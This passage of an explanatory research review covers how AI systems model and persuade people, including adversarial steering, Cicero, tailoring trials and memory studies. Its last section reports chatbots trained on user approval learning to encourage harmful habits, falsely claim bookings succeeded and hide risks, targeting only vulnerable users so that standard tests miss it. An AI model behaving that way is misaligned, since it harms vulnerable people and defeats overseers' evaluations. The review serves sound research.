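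A weaker classifier may provide no benefit. Message B is the better choice only if the probability that the patient is type 1 is below 44.4%. If the classifier is right 55% of the time, a patient it labels type 2 still has a 45% chance of being type 1, so the service should send her message A anyway. The classifier therefore never changes a decision, even though it does better than chance. A service that trusted its labels completely would achieve 44.9%, slightly worse than one with no user model.

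There is also no gain if one message is best for everyone. If B succeeded with 35% of the first type and 25% of the second, the service would send A to both, and even a perfect classifier would not improve the results.

A planner can also choose actions that help it learn more. If the service could ask a question that revealed each patient's type, its success rate would rise from 45% to 55% among those who answered. Asking would raise the overall success rate as long as it put off fewer than about 18% of patients. The question persuades nobody by itself, so a planner that looks only one message ahead would never ask it.

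### Steering people through a model of them

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a planner that looks many steps ahead. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the game so far, to predict people's choices in a simple game. They then froze this network and used it as a simulated player to train a second network, the adversary, which learned by reinforcement learning to steer the player towards a goal. This training took far too many games to run with people, so they tested the adversary on real players only afterwards.

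In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face appeared when a choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary placed rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to see them. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go back to the target. For them, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

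Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards, but not with the result of a simpler plan, such as rewarding the target heavily at the start. So it isn't clear how much of the effect required tracking each player. Adversaries were more effective against the kind of player they had trained on. One trained on a simple learning algorithm steered that algorithm to the target 73% of the time and simulated humans 58% of the time. The adversary trained on simulated humans steered them to the target 76% of the time and the algorithm 55% of the time.

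In the second game, the adversary planned using only a model of the population. People saw 350 symbols in a row and had to press a key for the 90% that meant "go" and hold back for the rest. The adversary could only rearrange the order of the symbols, and it never saw how anyone responded. People made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 they made when the order was random. The adversary had put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people's attention slips, but had spread them out enough that people didn't become alert again.

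In the third game, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It began with generous repayments to win people's trust, then cut them, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a player that chose its repayments at random. Another version was trained to make the two players' total earnings equal, and it left a smaller gap between those totals than random repayments did. The same method and model of people could therefore serve either goal.

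These adversaries did slightly worse against people than against the simulated players, for example 70% instead of 76% in the first game. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested the model on may have differed from the people they trained it on. A planner also tends to choose options that its model overrates. Suppose ten messages all work 40% of the time, and the model's estimates are typically off by 5 points. The highest estimate will be about 48%, and the planner will choose that message because of the error. The problem gets worse when the planner pushes people into situations that the training data don't cover. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this.

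Whittle (2021), in *AI can now learn to influence human behaviour*, calls the situations in these experiments limited and unrealistic, although he directed the research group where two of the three researchers worked. The players clicked on squares, pressed a key or chose how much to invest, and none of the games involved conversation.

### Cicero

Meta's Cicero had to plan through conversation. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Before each turn they negotiate in private, and then they all move at the same time. Nothing obliges anyone to keep a promise. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Cicero chooses what to do and say:

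1. It predicts what each player is likely to do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses the best move for itself in view of those predictions.
3. For the player it is writing to, it considers moves that the player would benefit from or seems likely to make, and picks the one that would help Cicero most.
4. A language model writes a message that fits both planned moves.
5. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would be bad strategy.

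Cicero repeats the planning every time it sends or receives a message. Its predictions draw on human play recorded in 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of them with dialogue. Bakhtin and colleagues had earlier tried an agent that learned only by playing against itself. The method produced superhuman play in two-player versions of the game but did poorly with several human players, even without dialogue, because the agent's play didn't fit the norms and expectations of its potential allies. Cicero's training therefore penalised it for straying too far from how people play.

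The plans also improved the messages. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its planned moves, compared with 83% for a version given the board state but not the plan. In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero could have earned that score by talking well or by moving well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. They ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three had their full language ability, could send only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The best kind of message added 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the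 game, compared with random messages, and the true effect could easily be zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

Copies of Cicero may respond to messages differently from people, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran about two dozen games with humans. To measure persuasion, they asked players to record their planned moves before negotiating. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient then dropped the original plan and made the suggested move. Cicero won nearly every game, including against top players, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players. People could also reliably tell which player was Cicero.

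The reassessment weakens the case that Cicero persuaded people, but Cicero's model of people could still have been useful. A planner can use predictions to change what people do, or to adapt to what they will do anyway. For example, a driver who expects the car ahead to brake benefits without influencing anyone. The agent that had learned only from itself failed, which suggests that knowing how people play was valuable, even if Cicero's messages rarely changed their plans.

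### Deciding what to reveal

The other use is planning to change someone's choice. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with MindGames, a task designed to measure whether a persuader can work out what a target knows and wants, then use this to change what she does. The persuader has all the information about three policy proposals, and the target has only some of it. The persuader may not lie, so it has to choose which facts to reveal.

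The table gives an invented example with the same structure. The target wants faster development of AI and more public trust in it, and each is worth one point to her. She doesn't yet know the facts marked with a question mark.

| Proposal | Effect on speed | Effect on trust | Score as she sees it | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (?) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | +1 (?) | +1 (?) | 0 | 2 |
| C | +1 | −1 (?) | 1 | 0 |

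The person being persuaded starts out preferring option C, and the persuader wants her to choose option A. If the persuader tells her only that A increases speed, the two options tie, and she keeps her first choice. If the persuader also tells her that C reduces trust, she chooses A. But if the persuader tells her everything, she chooses option B. To find the right two facts, the persuader has to know what she values and what she already knows.

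In the original test, the target was a program that always chose the proposal that scored highest on the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half the persuader had to ask.

With the information hidden, 124 people succeeded in 29% of their games. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 11 percentage points lower, which was not significantly better than chance, generously estimated at 10%. With the information visible, o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. So o1-preview could plan well when given a complete user model but was bad at building one.

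o1-preview mostly failed to ask what the target knew and wanted. People began by finding this out, and revealed an average of 0.5 facts in their first message, while o1-preview revealed 2.3. A hint that questions might help did not raise o1-preview's success rate much. Showing it one successful game raised the rate to 60%, and making it choose explicitly between asking and revealing on every turn raised it to 80%, though each variant had only 20 games. Moore and colleagues conclude that such models don't represent other agents in the way people do. The variants suggest a more modest conclusion, at least for o1-preview, which could do most of the task once something prompted it to ask. A developer could build that prompt into a product.

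### Persuading people without asking

The program in MindGames responds only to what changes its score, so charm and repetition have no effect. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with people. In one version, the human targets had to act on values the researchers assigned. In the other, they acted on their own values, and a persuader in the visible condition saw the targets' answers to a few survey questions.

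| Target | Persuader | Success, information hidden | Success, information visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 failed in the same way as o1-preview. But it persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, and its lead was statistically significant in both visible conditions. When it faced people with assigned values and had no information about them, it asked about their knowledge or values an average of only 0.4 times per game and still persuaded about half of them.

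Moore and colleagues checked what the program would have chosen after reading the same conversations, and found that o3 would have persuaded it only 2% of the time. The human targets' choices were almost never worse for them than the program's and were sometimes better, so they weren't being foolish. People volunteered what they wanted to know, so o3 didn't have to ask. They may also have gone along with o3 when two options looked equally good, whereas the program always kept its first choice. When people acted on their own values, o3 could also try to change what they cared about.

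Developers who test a planner only on a rational simulated user could therefore underestimate what it can do to people. The results also bear on how useful a user model is. When people kept their own values, o3 succeeded in 43% of 23 games without their survey answers and in 94% of 18 games after seeing a few. That is a large gain if it is real, but the researchers had excluded more than half of all the games in this version, mostly because a target's first choice didn't match the values inferred from the survey. When they relaxed that rule, the gain was no longer significant. With assigned values, the gain from 51% to 66% could also have been chance. The human persuaders did not benefit significantly in either version.

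o3 dates from April 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. They may ask more questions without being prompted, but that would need testing.

### Choosing an argument from someone's history

A chatbot with a memory wouldn't need to ask, because it could look up what the user has said before. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the two-hour interviews) tests whether this helps to predict which arguments will persuade someone. The data come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes it. The outcomes are therefore real, although people who post there have invited others to persuade them.

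The average history contained 784 earlier posts and comments, too many to use at once. The system reads the new post and writes a question about its author, such as whether she puts individual freedom above collective benefit in healthcare. It searches her history for relevant entries and summarises them in a profile. A language model then uses the post, the profile and a comment to predict whether the comment will earn a delta. Without profiles labelled as correct in advance, the researchers trained the system to prefer profiles that had led to accurate predictions.

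The table compares predictions with and without the profile. F1 is the combined measure used in the Dutch births challenge. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen persuasive comment than to an unpersuasive one, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Predicting model | F1 without profile | F1 with profile | AUC without profile | AUC with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
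| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The rise in F1 from 0.33 to 0.47 doesn't necessarily mean the model got better at telling good arguments from bad ones, because a model that predicts "yes" too rarely can raise its F1 just by predicting it more often. A planner choosing between messages needs to rank them. AUC measures this as the chance that a model ranks a persuasive comment above an unpersuasive one. Giving the larger Llama someone's history raised that chance from 65% to 68%. For GPT-4o mini, the history did not improve the ranking.

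Generic summaries of the user's history sometimes made predictions worse. Three existing summarization methods lowered GPT-4o mini's F1 from 0.25 to about 0.1. A profile that helped one model make predictions did not necessarily help another, so its usefulness depended partly on the model using it. The study also only predicted the effects of comments that people had already written, and did not use the predictions to choose an argument and then check whether it worked.

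### Simulated clients

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations and included some models from 2026, but the people were simulated. A language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, plays a client with a detailed profile that the persuader can't see. The persuader tries to change the client's opinion in a debate, improve the client's outlook in a counselling session, or get the client to agree to an everyday request such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 also scores the persuader's effect on the client, using a 9-point scale.

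All ten models wrote good arguments, but their average effect scores ranged from 4.05 to 5.79. GPT-5.1 scored highest, ahead of the newer DeepSeek-v4-pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Han and colleagues gave the persuaders the client's true profile and told them to plan with it, effect scores in debates rose by an average of 18%.

They then tried imperfect profiles on two models. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the persuader. The "wrong" profile was the least similar one in the database, and the two inferred profiles came from models that had read the conversation so far.

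| Profile given to the persuader | Debate | Counselling | Everyday request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 5.25 | 3.34 |
| Wrong | 5.17 | 5.44 | 3.08 |
| Inferred by DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5.64 | 5.48 | 3.42 |
| Inferred by a small model trained for the task | 5.70 | 5.64 | 3.82 |
| True | 5.87 | 5.50 | 4.53 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from accurate information about the client. The results for everyday requests support this, because the true profile helped a lot and the wrong one hurt. The results for debates and counselling are less clear, because a profile of the wrong person provided about a third of the true profile's gain in debates and three quarters of it in counselling. Some of the benefit may come from having any profile to plan around.

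The inferred profiles weren't very accurate. On a scale where a perfect match with the true profile scores 100, the small model's profiles scored 52 in debates and the wrong profiles scored 47. Yet the small model's profiles worked almost as well as the true ones. Han and colleagues suggest that a persuader needs only the few details that bear on the conversation, which would fit the survey studies in which seven relevant questions worked better than a full history. But in these tests one model played the persuader, the client and the judge, so the persuader may also have done well because it could predict how a model like itself responds.

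Longer conversations improved persuasion more than they improved adaptation to the client. When five of the models debated for six turns instead of three, the stronger ones kept becoming more persuasive, but their adaptation scores levelled off earlier.

The check against real people involved only five, who described themselves and had 50 conversations with one persuader. The persuader also talked to simulated versions of them. Its average scores were similar with the people and the simulations, but across individual conversations, the correlation between its effect on a person and its effect on the simulation was only 0.45. DeepSeek-v3.2 was still the judge, so even these scores are a language model's estimates of whether a person had changed their mind.

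## Whether knowing the person makes a system more persuasive

An accurate profile helped the persuaders in Ψ-Bench, but their clients were simulated. The clearest test with real people is to assign them randomly to two groups. Both groups talk to the same model, which has the same goal each time but receives information about the people in only one group. Many well-known trials instead compare a personalised AI with a human persuader. These trials can show that the AI is persuasive, but not how much of that comes from knowing the person.

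### Trials that found an advantage

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) compared untailored messages with messages ChatGPT wrote to fit a psychological profile, such as a personality trait or a political ideology. The subjects ranged from consumer products to health. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people in total, the tailored messages had significantly more influence. The outcomes included how persuasive people found a message and how much they were willing to pay or donate.

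In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) began with ten political adverts that had run on Facebook in the UK. A language model scored how much each advert would appeal to people high in openness. Two groups, of 440 and 804 people, rated how persuasive the adverts were. The match between an advert and a person's own openness helped predict the rating, though the effects were small.

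Ratings like these are a poor guide to whether anyone has changed their mind. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 British people discussed a topic, such as higher taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5 that argued for or against it. People rated the model as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved more when it disagreed with them. Some of that movement may be noise, because people who give a strong answer by chance tend to give a milder one the next time.

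Conversation gives a persuader more chances to use what it knows about someone. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied short online debates in which GPT-4 sometimes had sociodemographic information about its opponent. According to Eder and colleagues, GPT-4 with this information was 81.7% more likely than a human debater to increase someone's agreement. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the same result as GPT-4 winning roughly two thirds of the time. The two figures agree if the 81.7% refers to odds, since odds of 1.82 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64%.

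Either way, the 81.7% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with a human, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 would have had without the information. Eder and colleagues add that the information made GPT-4 more effective, but that figure does not measure the gain.

Meguellati and colleagues' own research also doesn't compare tailored adverts with generic ones. In their first study, 400 people saw adverts written for people high in openness or neuroticism, and preferred the AI's version to a human copywriter's 51.1% of the time, which is no better than chance. In the second, 800 people saw adverts built on general principles, such as appeals to authority or to what most people do, and preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. Without a direct comparison, the higher figure doesn't show that general principles work better than tailoring. The second study also added images, and the AI's adverts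 combined pictures and text better, which could explain some of the difference.

### Trials that found little or none

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts discuss their earlier test of political messages that a language model had tailored to people's demographic attributes. The tailored messages were no more persuasive than the others.

The small benefit from tailoring in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* comes from much larger trials, with about 77,000 people. The chatbots used people's demographics or their initial opinion on the issue. The researchers tried putting this information in the instructions, training the model further on tailored conversations, and using a personalised model to score possible replies. Tailoring mattered less than how they trained and instructed the chatbot in general.

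Another set of political trials shows how tailoring can look more effective than it is. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four experiments by Lin and colleagues, a different team from the one behind AI YOU. In three of them, every participant talked to a chatbot that tailored its answers to their stated political preferences. When the researchers analysed these conversations afterwards, personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Conversations with more tailoring may have differed in other ways; for example, people already open to persuasion may have told the chatbot more about themselves.

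Small trials can miss a small benefit from tailoring. Suppose people's opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, and tailoring adds half a point, as a perfect user model did in the earlier example of arguments about cost and safety. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting this reliably takes 16 × (20/0.5)², or 25,600, people in each group. Adjusting for people's starting opinions reduces this to about 9,200 if opinions before and after correlate at 0.8. Most of the trials described here had far fewer people, so a null result in one of them doesn't rule out a small effect.

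### Which traits should count

Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the ChatGPT messages, replied to Hackenburg and Margetts's null result in a letter. As Yazan and colleagues summarise their argument, tailoring a message to someone's demographics or opinions shouldn't help if those don't matter to her. A woman who rarely thinks of herself as a northerner has little reason to respond to an argument addressed to northerners. Teeny and Matz recommend tailoring messages to richer characteristics, such as personality traits or basic moral concerns.

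Hackenburg and Margetts replied that they had never claimed tailoring doesn't work. They had tested one model with one way of writing its instructions, and had said at the time that their result might be a lower bound on what tailoring could do. They expected other experiments to find benefits. The two sides disagree more about what the null result showed than about whether tailoring can work.

Later trials only partly support the idea that personality is the right thing to match. Eder and colleagues also varied whether their model behaved like an extrovert or an introvert. Both versions changed opinions by the same amount, and matching the model's personality to the user's made no detectable difference. But Eder and colleagues changed how the model behaved, whereas Teeny and Matz recommend changing which reasons it gives.

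*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested both. In the study, 240 people ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. GPT-5.4 argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the person had chosen, and used the same evidence with everyone. For half the participants, it adapted its style to their Big Five scores, for example by using exclamation marks with extroverts. Separately, for half the participants, it tied every argument to their values or to facts about their life, such as their job, age or income.

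Adapting the style had no reliable effect on rankings. When the AI tied its arguments to the person's life, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Participants also moved further towards the AI's ranking. With 120 people in each group, the true difference could be between about 12 and 36 percentage points. Participants felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy.

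This is some of the best evidence that knowing the person helps, but GPT-5.4 used the information to make an arbitrary recommendation sound suitable, not to predict which company would suit anyone. The trial also doesn't settle which traits should count, because the personal facts included demographics as well as values, and the researchers used personality only to adjust the style.

Yazan and colleagues found the opposite with a similar method. Their 407 participants decided whether a fictional city should approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then gave everyone the same arguments against the experts. It explained the arguments to some people with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. To seem warmer, it added greetings, praise and emojis for some people.

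The plain version lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding analogies or warmth alone made the AI less persuasive, but adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, and neither analogies nor warmth detectably affected these decisions.

The results likely conflict because the personal details differed in relevance. Someone's age and income affect how much investment risk makes sense for her, but her hobby has no bearing on whether a flood barrier will fail. How the assistants tailored their explanations may have mattered too. The flood assistant told people it was basing its explanations on their background, which could have seemed clumsy.

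### Debaters, canvassers and a word limit

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with expert persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, an AI or a human argued by text for one of ten UK policy positions, typically for about 14 minutes, without telling the other person which it was. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

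The table shows how much each group of humans shifted opinions compared with a non-political chat, and how much more AI shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
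| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As part of the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI, read its instructions, and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

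The paper's main text mentions no user profile. The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the *Levers* trials. The models could adapt to what people wrote during the conversation, but so could the human persuaders. An AI can therefore beat expert persuaders without a stored model of the person. The experiments don't show whether a profile would have increased the AI's lead, because none of them compared an AI that had one with an AI that didn't.

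The AI wrote much faster, producing 294 words in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

This tie is also indirect evidence that the models weren't much better than debaters at working out what would persuade a particular person. Choosing the right argument for the person matters more when a persuader can write only a few sentences, so models that were much better at it should have won when messages were equally long. They only tied, despite writing more in total: around 350 words over an average of 6.4 turns, compared with the debaters' 280 words over 4.7 turns.

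Trying to connect with the person did not help human persuaders much either. They reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts.

The word limit cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they shifted opinion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations between group averages, so they don't prove that the claims caused the difference.

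Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive, but cannot tell which of them apply. Each claim may add a little, a long list may simply look like a strong case, or a person may be more likely to come across a claim that suits her. If the third is right, an AI can compensate for a weak user model by making more claims.

Suppose a person will change her mind if she meets at least one claim that suits her, and one claim in ten does. A user model doubles that to two in ten. If the claims are independent, her chances of changing her mind are:

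| | 12 claims | 37 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Without a user model | 72% | 98% |
| With a user model | 93% | Almost 100% |

The user model adds 21 points when there is room for 12 claims, but only 2 when there is room for 37. This suggests that knowing the person should help most when a persuader has to be brief, as in an advert or a text message. That may be one reason tailoring helped Matz and colleagues' messages more than the long political conversations, although it doesn't explain why tailoring didn't improve Hackenburg and Margetts's messages.

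A user model can also help a campaign decide whom to contact, even if everyone contacted gets the same arguments. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, but 3.7 points among those at the 75th, who had less room to move. The lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had previously raised funds for Save the Children, to raise money for the charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, so this result too came from a general strategy.

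Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Lasting influence may therefore depend on repeated conversations, which would also give a chatbot with memory more chances to learn about the person.

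### Telling a model to manipulate

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies that varied the AI's tactics instead of its knowledge of the person. The studies included 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. In one condition, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had the goal without those instructions. A third group read information cards instead of talking to the AI.

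The study tested whether exploiting psychological weaknesses works better than ordinary argument, but it did not compare results with and without a user profile. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The instructions made the model better at strengthening people's existing preferences about investments and at reversing their preferences about health supplements.

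Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The comparisons pooled the conditions, so they don't show that the AI worked differently in India. But they are a good reason not to assume that a population model built in one country will work in another.

### Five days of relationship advice

These trials measured the effect of a message or of individual conversations. A chatbot that learns about people over time could also change how much they trust it or tell it. Another Google DeepMind team studied this in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days.

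The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group's chatbot kept no memory between sessions. The second group's received a growing summary of the person's earlier conversations, and the third group's received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, personality and habits. People in the second and third groups rated their chatbots as clearly more personalised than people in the first group did.

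Most changes over the five days were similar in all three groups.

| Outcome | Over the five days | Difference made by personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | Increased | None detected |
| Seeing it as competent and useful | Increased | None detected |
| How deep and intimate people said the conversations were | Increased | None detected |
| Personal details people revealed, counted from their messages | Increased | Increased faster with memory |
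| Willingness to take its advice | Increased | Lower at first in both personalised groups |

If the trial hadn't included the forgetful chatbot, researchers could easily have credited personalisation with the growing closeness. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that repeated use caused all of the changes. The topic also changed each day, and some topics may invite more personal answers than others.

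After the first session, people were surprisingly less willing to follow advice from a personalised chatbot than from one that wasn't personalised. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on yet, but it had the same personalisation instructions as the survey group's chatbot, so those instructions may have put people off. Willingness then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group, which largely caught up.

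The change in how much people disclosed matters most for the claim about learning. The number of personal details per conversation rose by about 0.25 a day in the memory group and 0.16 in the group without personalisation. The memory group averaged 3.34 details per conversation and the other group 3.04, a difference of roughly 1.5 details over the five days. The difference in averages narrowly missed statistical significance, but the difference in growth was significant before any correction for the number of outcomes tested.

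The memory group did not report more intimate conversations than the others. If the pattern is real, people may tell a chatbot more because it remembers them, without noticing. The chatbot would then have more to remember and could build a more detailed user model than expected from its early conversations. However, the effect was small over five days.

The trial also tested whether people accepted bad suggestions. After the last session, the AI proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible ones. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons.

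People in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but those in the survey group did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using survey data seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person, though the trial did not test this explanation.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues reported another longitudinal trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They mainly varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its users, but also whether it could see earlier conversations. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations did not affect users' social and emotional health or how appealing they found the chatbot. It did make them more likely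 to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and to think that AI is conscious. Seeing a chatbot as a friend might make someone easier to influence later, as Liesl Yearsley believed from her time at Cognea, but the trial's reported outcomes did not include persuasion.

### Months of memory

None of these trials tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it can draw on months of conversations with a person. The persuasion trials used short profiles or none, and the memory in the DeepMind trial covered at most four earlier sessions. The chatbots in that trial were also instructed to use what people had stated and not to speculate beyond it. The trial therefore tested a chatbot that remembers facts, while the claim is about one that works out how a person thinks.

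A direct test would recruit people who have used a chatbot for months and randomly assign each of them to talk to it with its memory on or off. The researchers would then measure a decision with real consequences, preferably after several conversations. They could also compare a chatbot that only recalls what a person has said with one that also predicts which argument will persuade that person. This comparison would show whether the psychological model makes the chatbot more persuasive than recall alone.

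Companies with memory products already have the users and conversation histories for such a test. They could run much of it by switching memory off for a random share of consenting users. A university team starting from scratch would have to wait months for memories to accumulate.

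## What systems learn when trained on users' reactions

In the persuasion trials, researchers told the chatbots what to argue for. A chatbot can also influence people without such instructions if its training rewards it for their approval. It may even learn to treat different people differently, although nobody asked it to model them.

An invented example shows why. A chatbot talks to people tempted to gamble, and it can either encourage them or be honest about the risks. The table shows the share of users who would give a thumbs up.

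| | Users who want encouragement | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 90% | 10% |
| Be honest | 30% | 70% |

Suppose 2% of users want encouragement. Being honest with everyone earns approval 69.2% of the time, and encouraging everyone earns it 11.6% of the time. Encouraging only the 2% and being honest with the rest earns it 70.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards this last approach, for the extra 1.2 percentage points, if something in the conversation identifies the 2%.

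Encouragement raises the chatbot's expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to want it. The odds start at 1 to 49, so by Bayes' rule, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among users who want encouragement as among the others. Any cue that meets this threshold will work, so the chatbot doesn't have to detect that someone is lonely or impulsive. It can rely on a phrase that tends to come before a thumbs up for encouragement.

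### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Each round of their training had four steps:

1. The chatbot replies to simulated users, whose opening messages another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has written.
2. A language model playing the user rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
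4. Training makes replies that earned a thumbs up more likely and replies that earned a thumbs down less likely.

The table shows what the chatbot learned when every user was willing to reward harmful replies.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking system fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
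| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds, though most went against the model's safety training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card addiction said she was thinking of selling medication from her workplace, and the trained chatbot called her plan clever. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, developed similar habits.

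In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then mixed users who rewarded harmful replies with users who didn't. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, which presented some as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish this chatbot from the original model, because they contained nothing that triggered the harmful behaviour.

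The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while planning to deceive the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of finding reasons for what they already want to do. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

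### Red armbands

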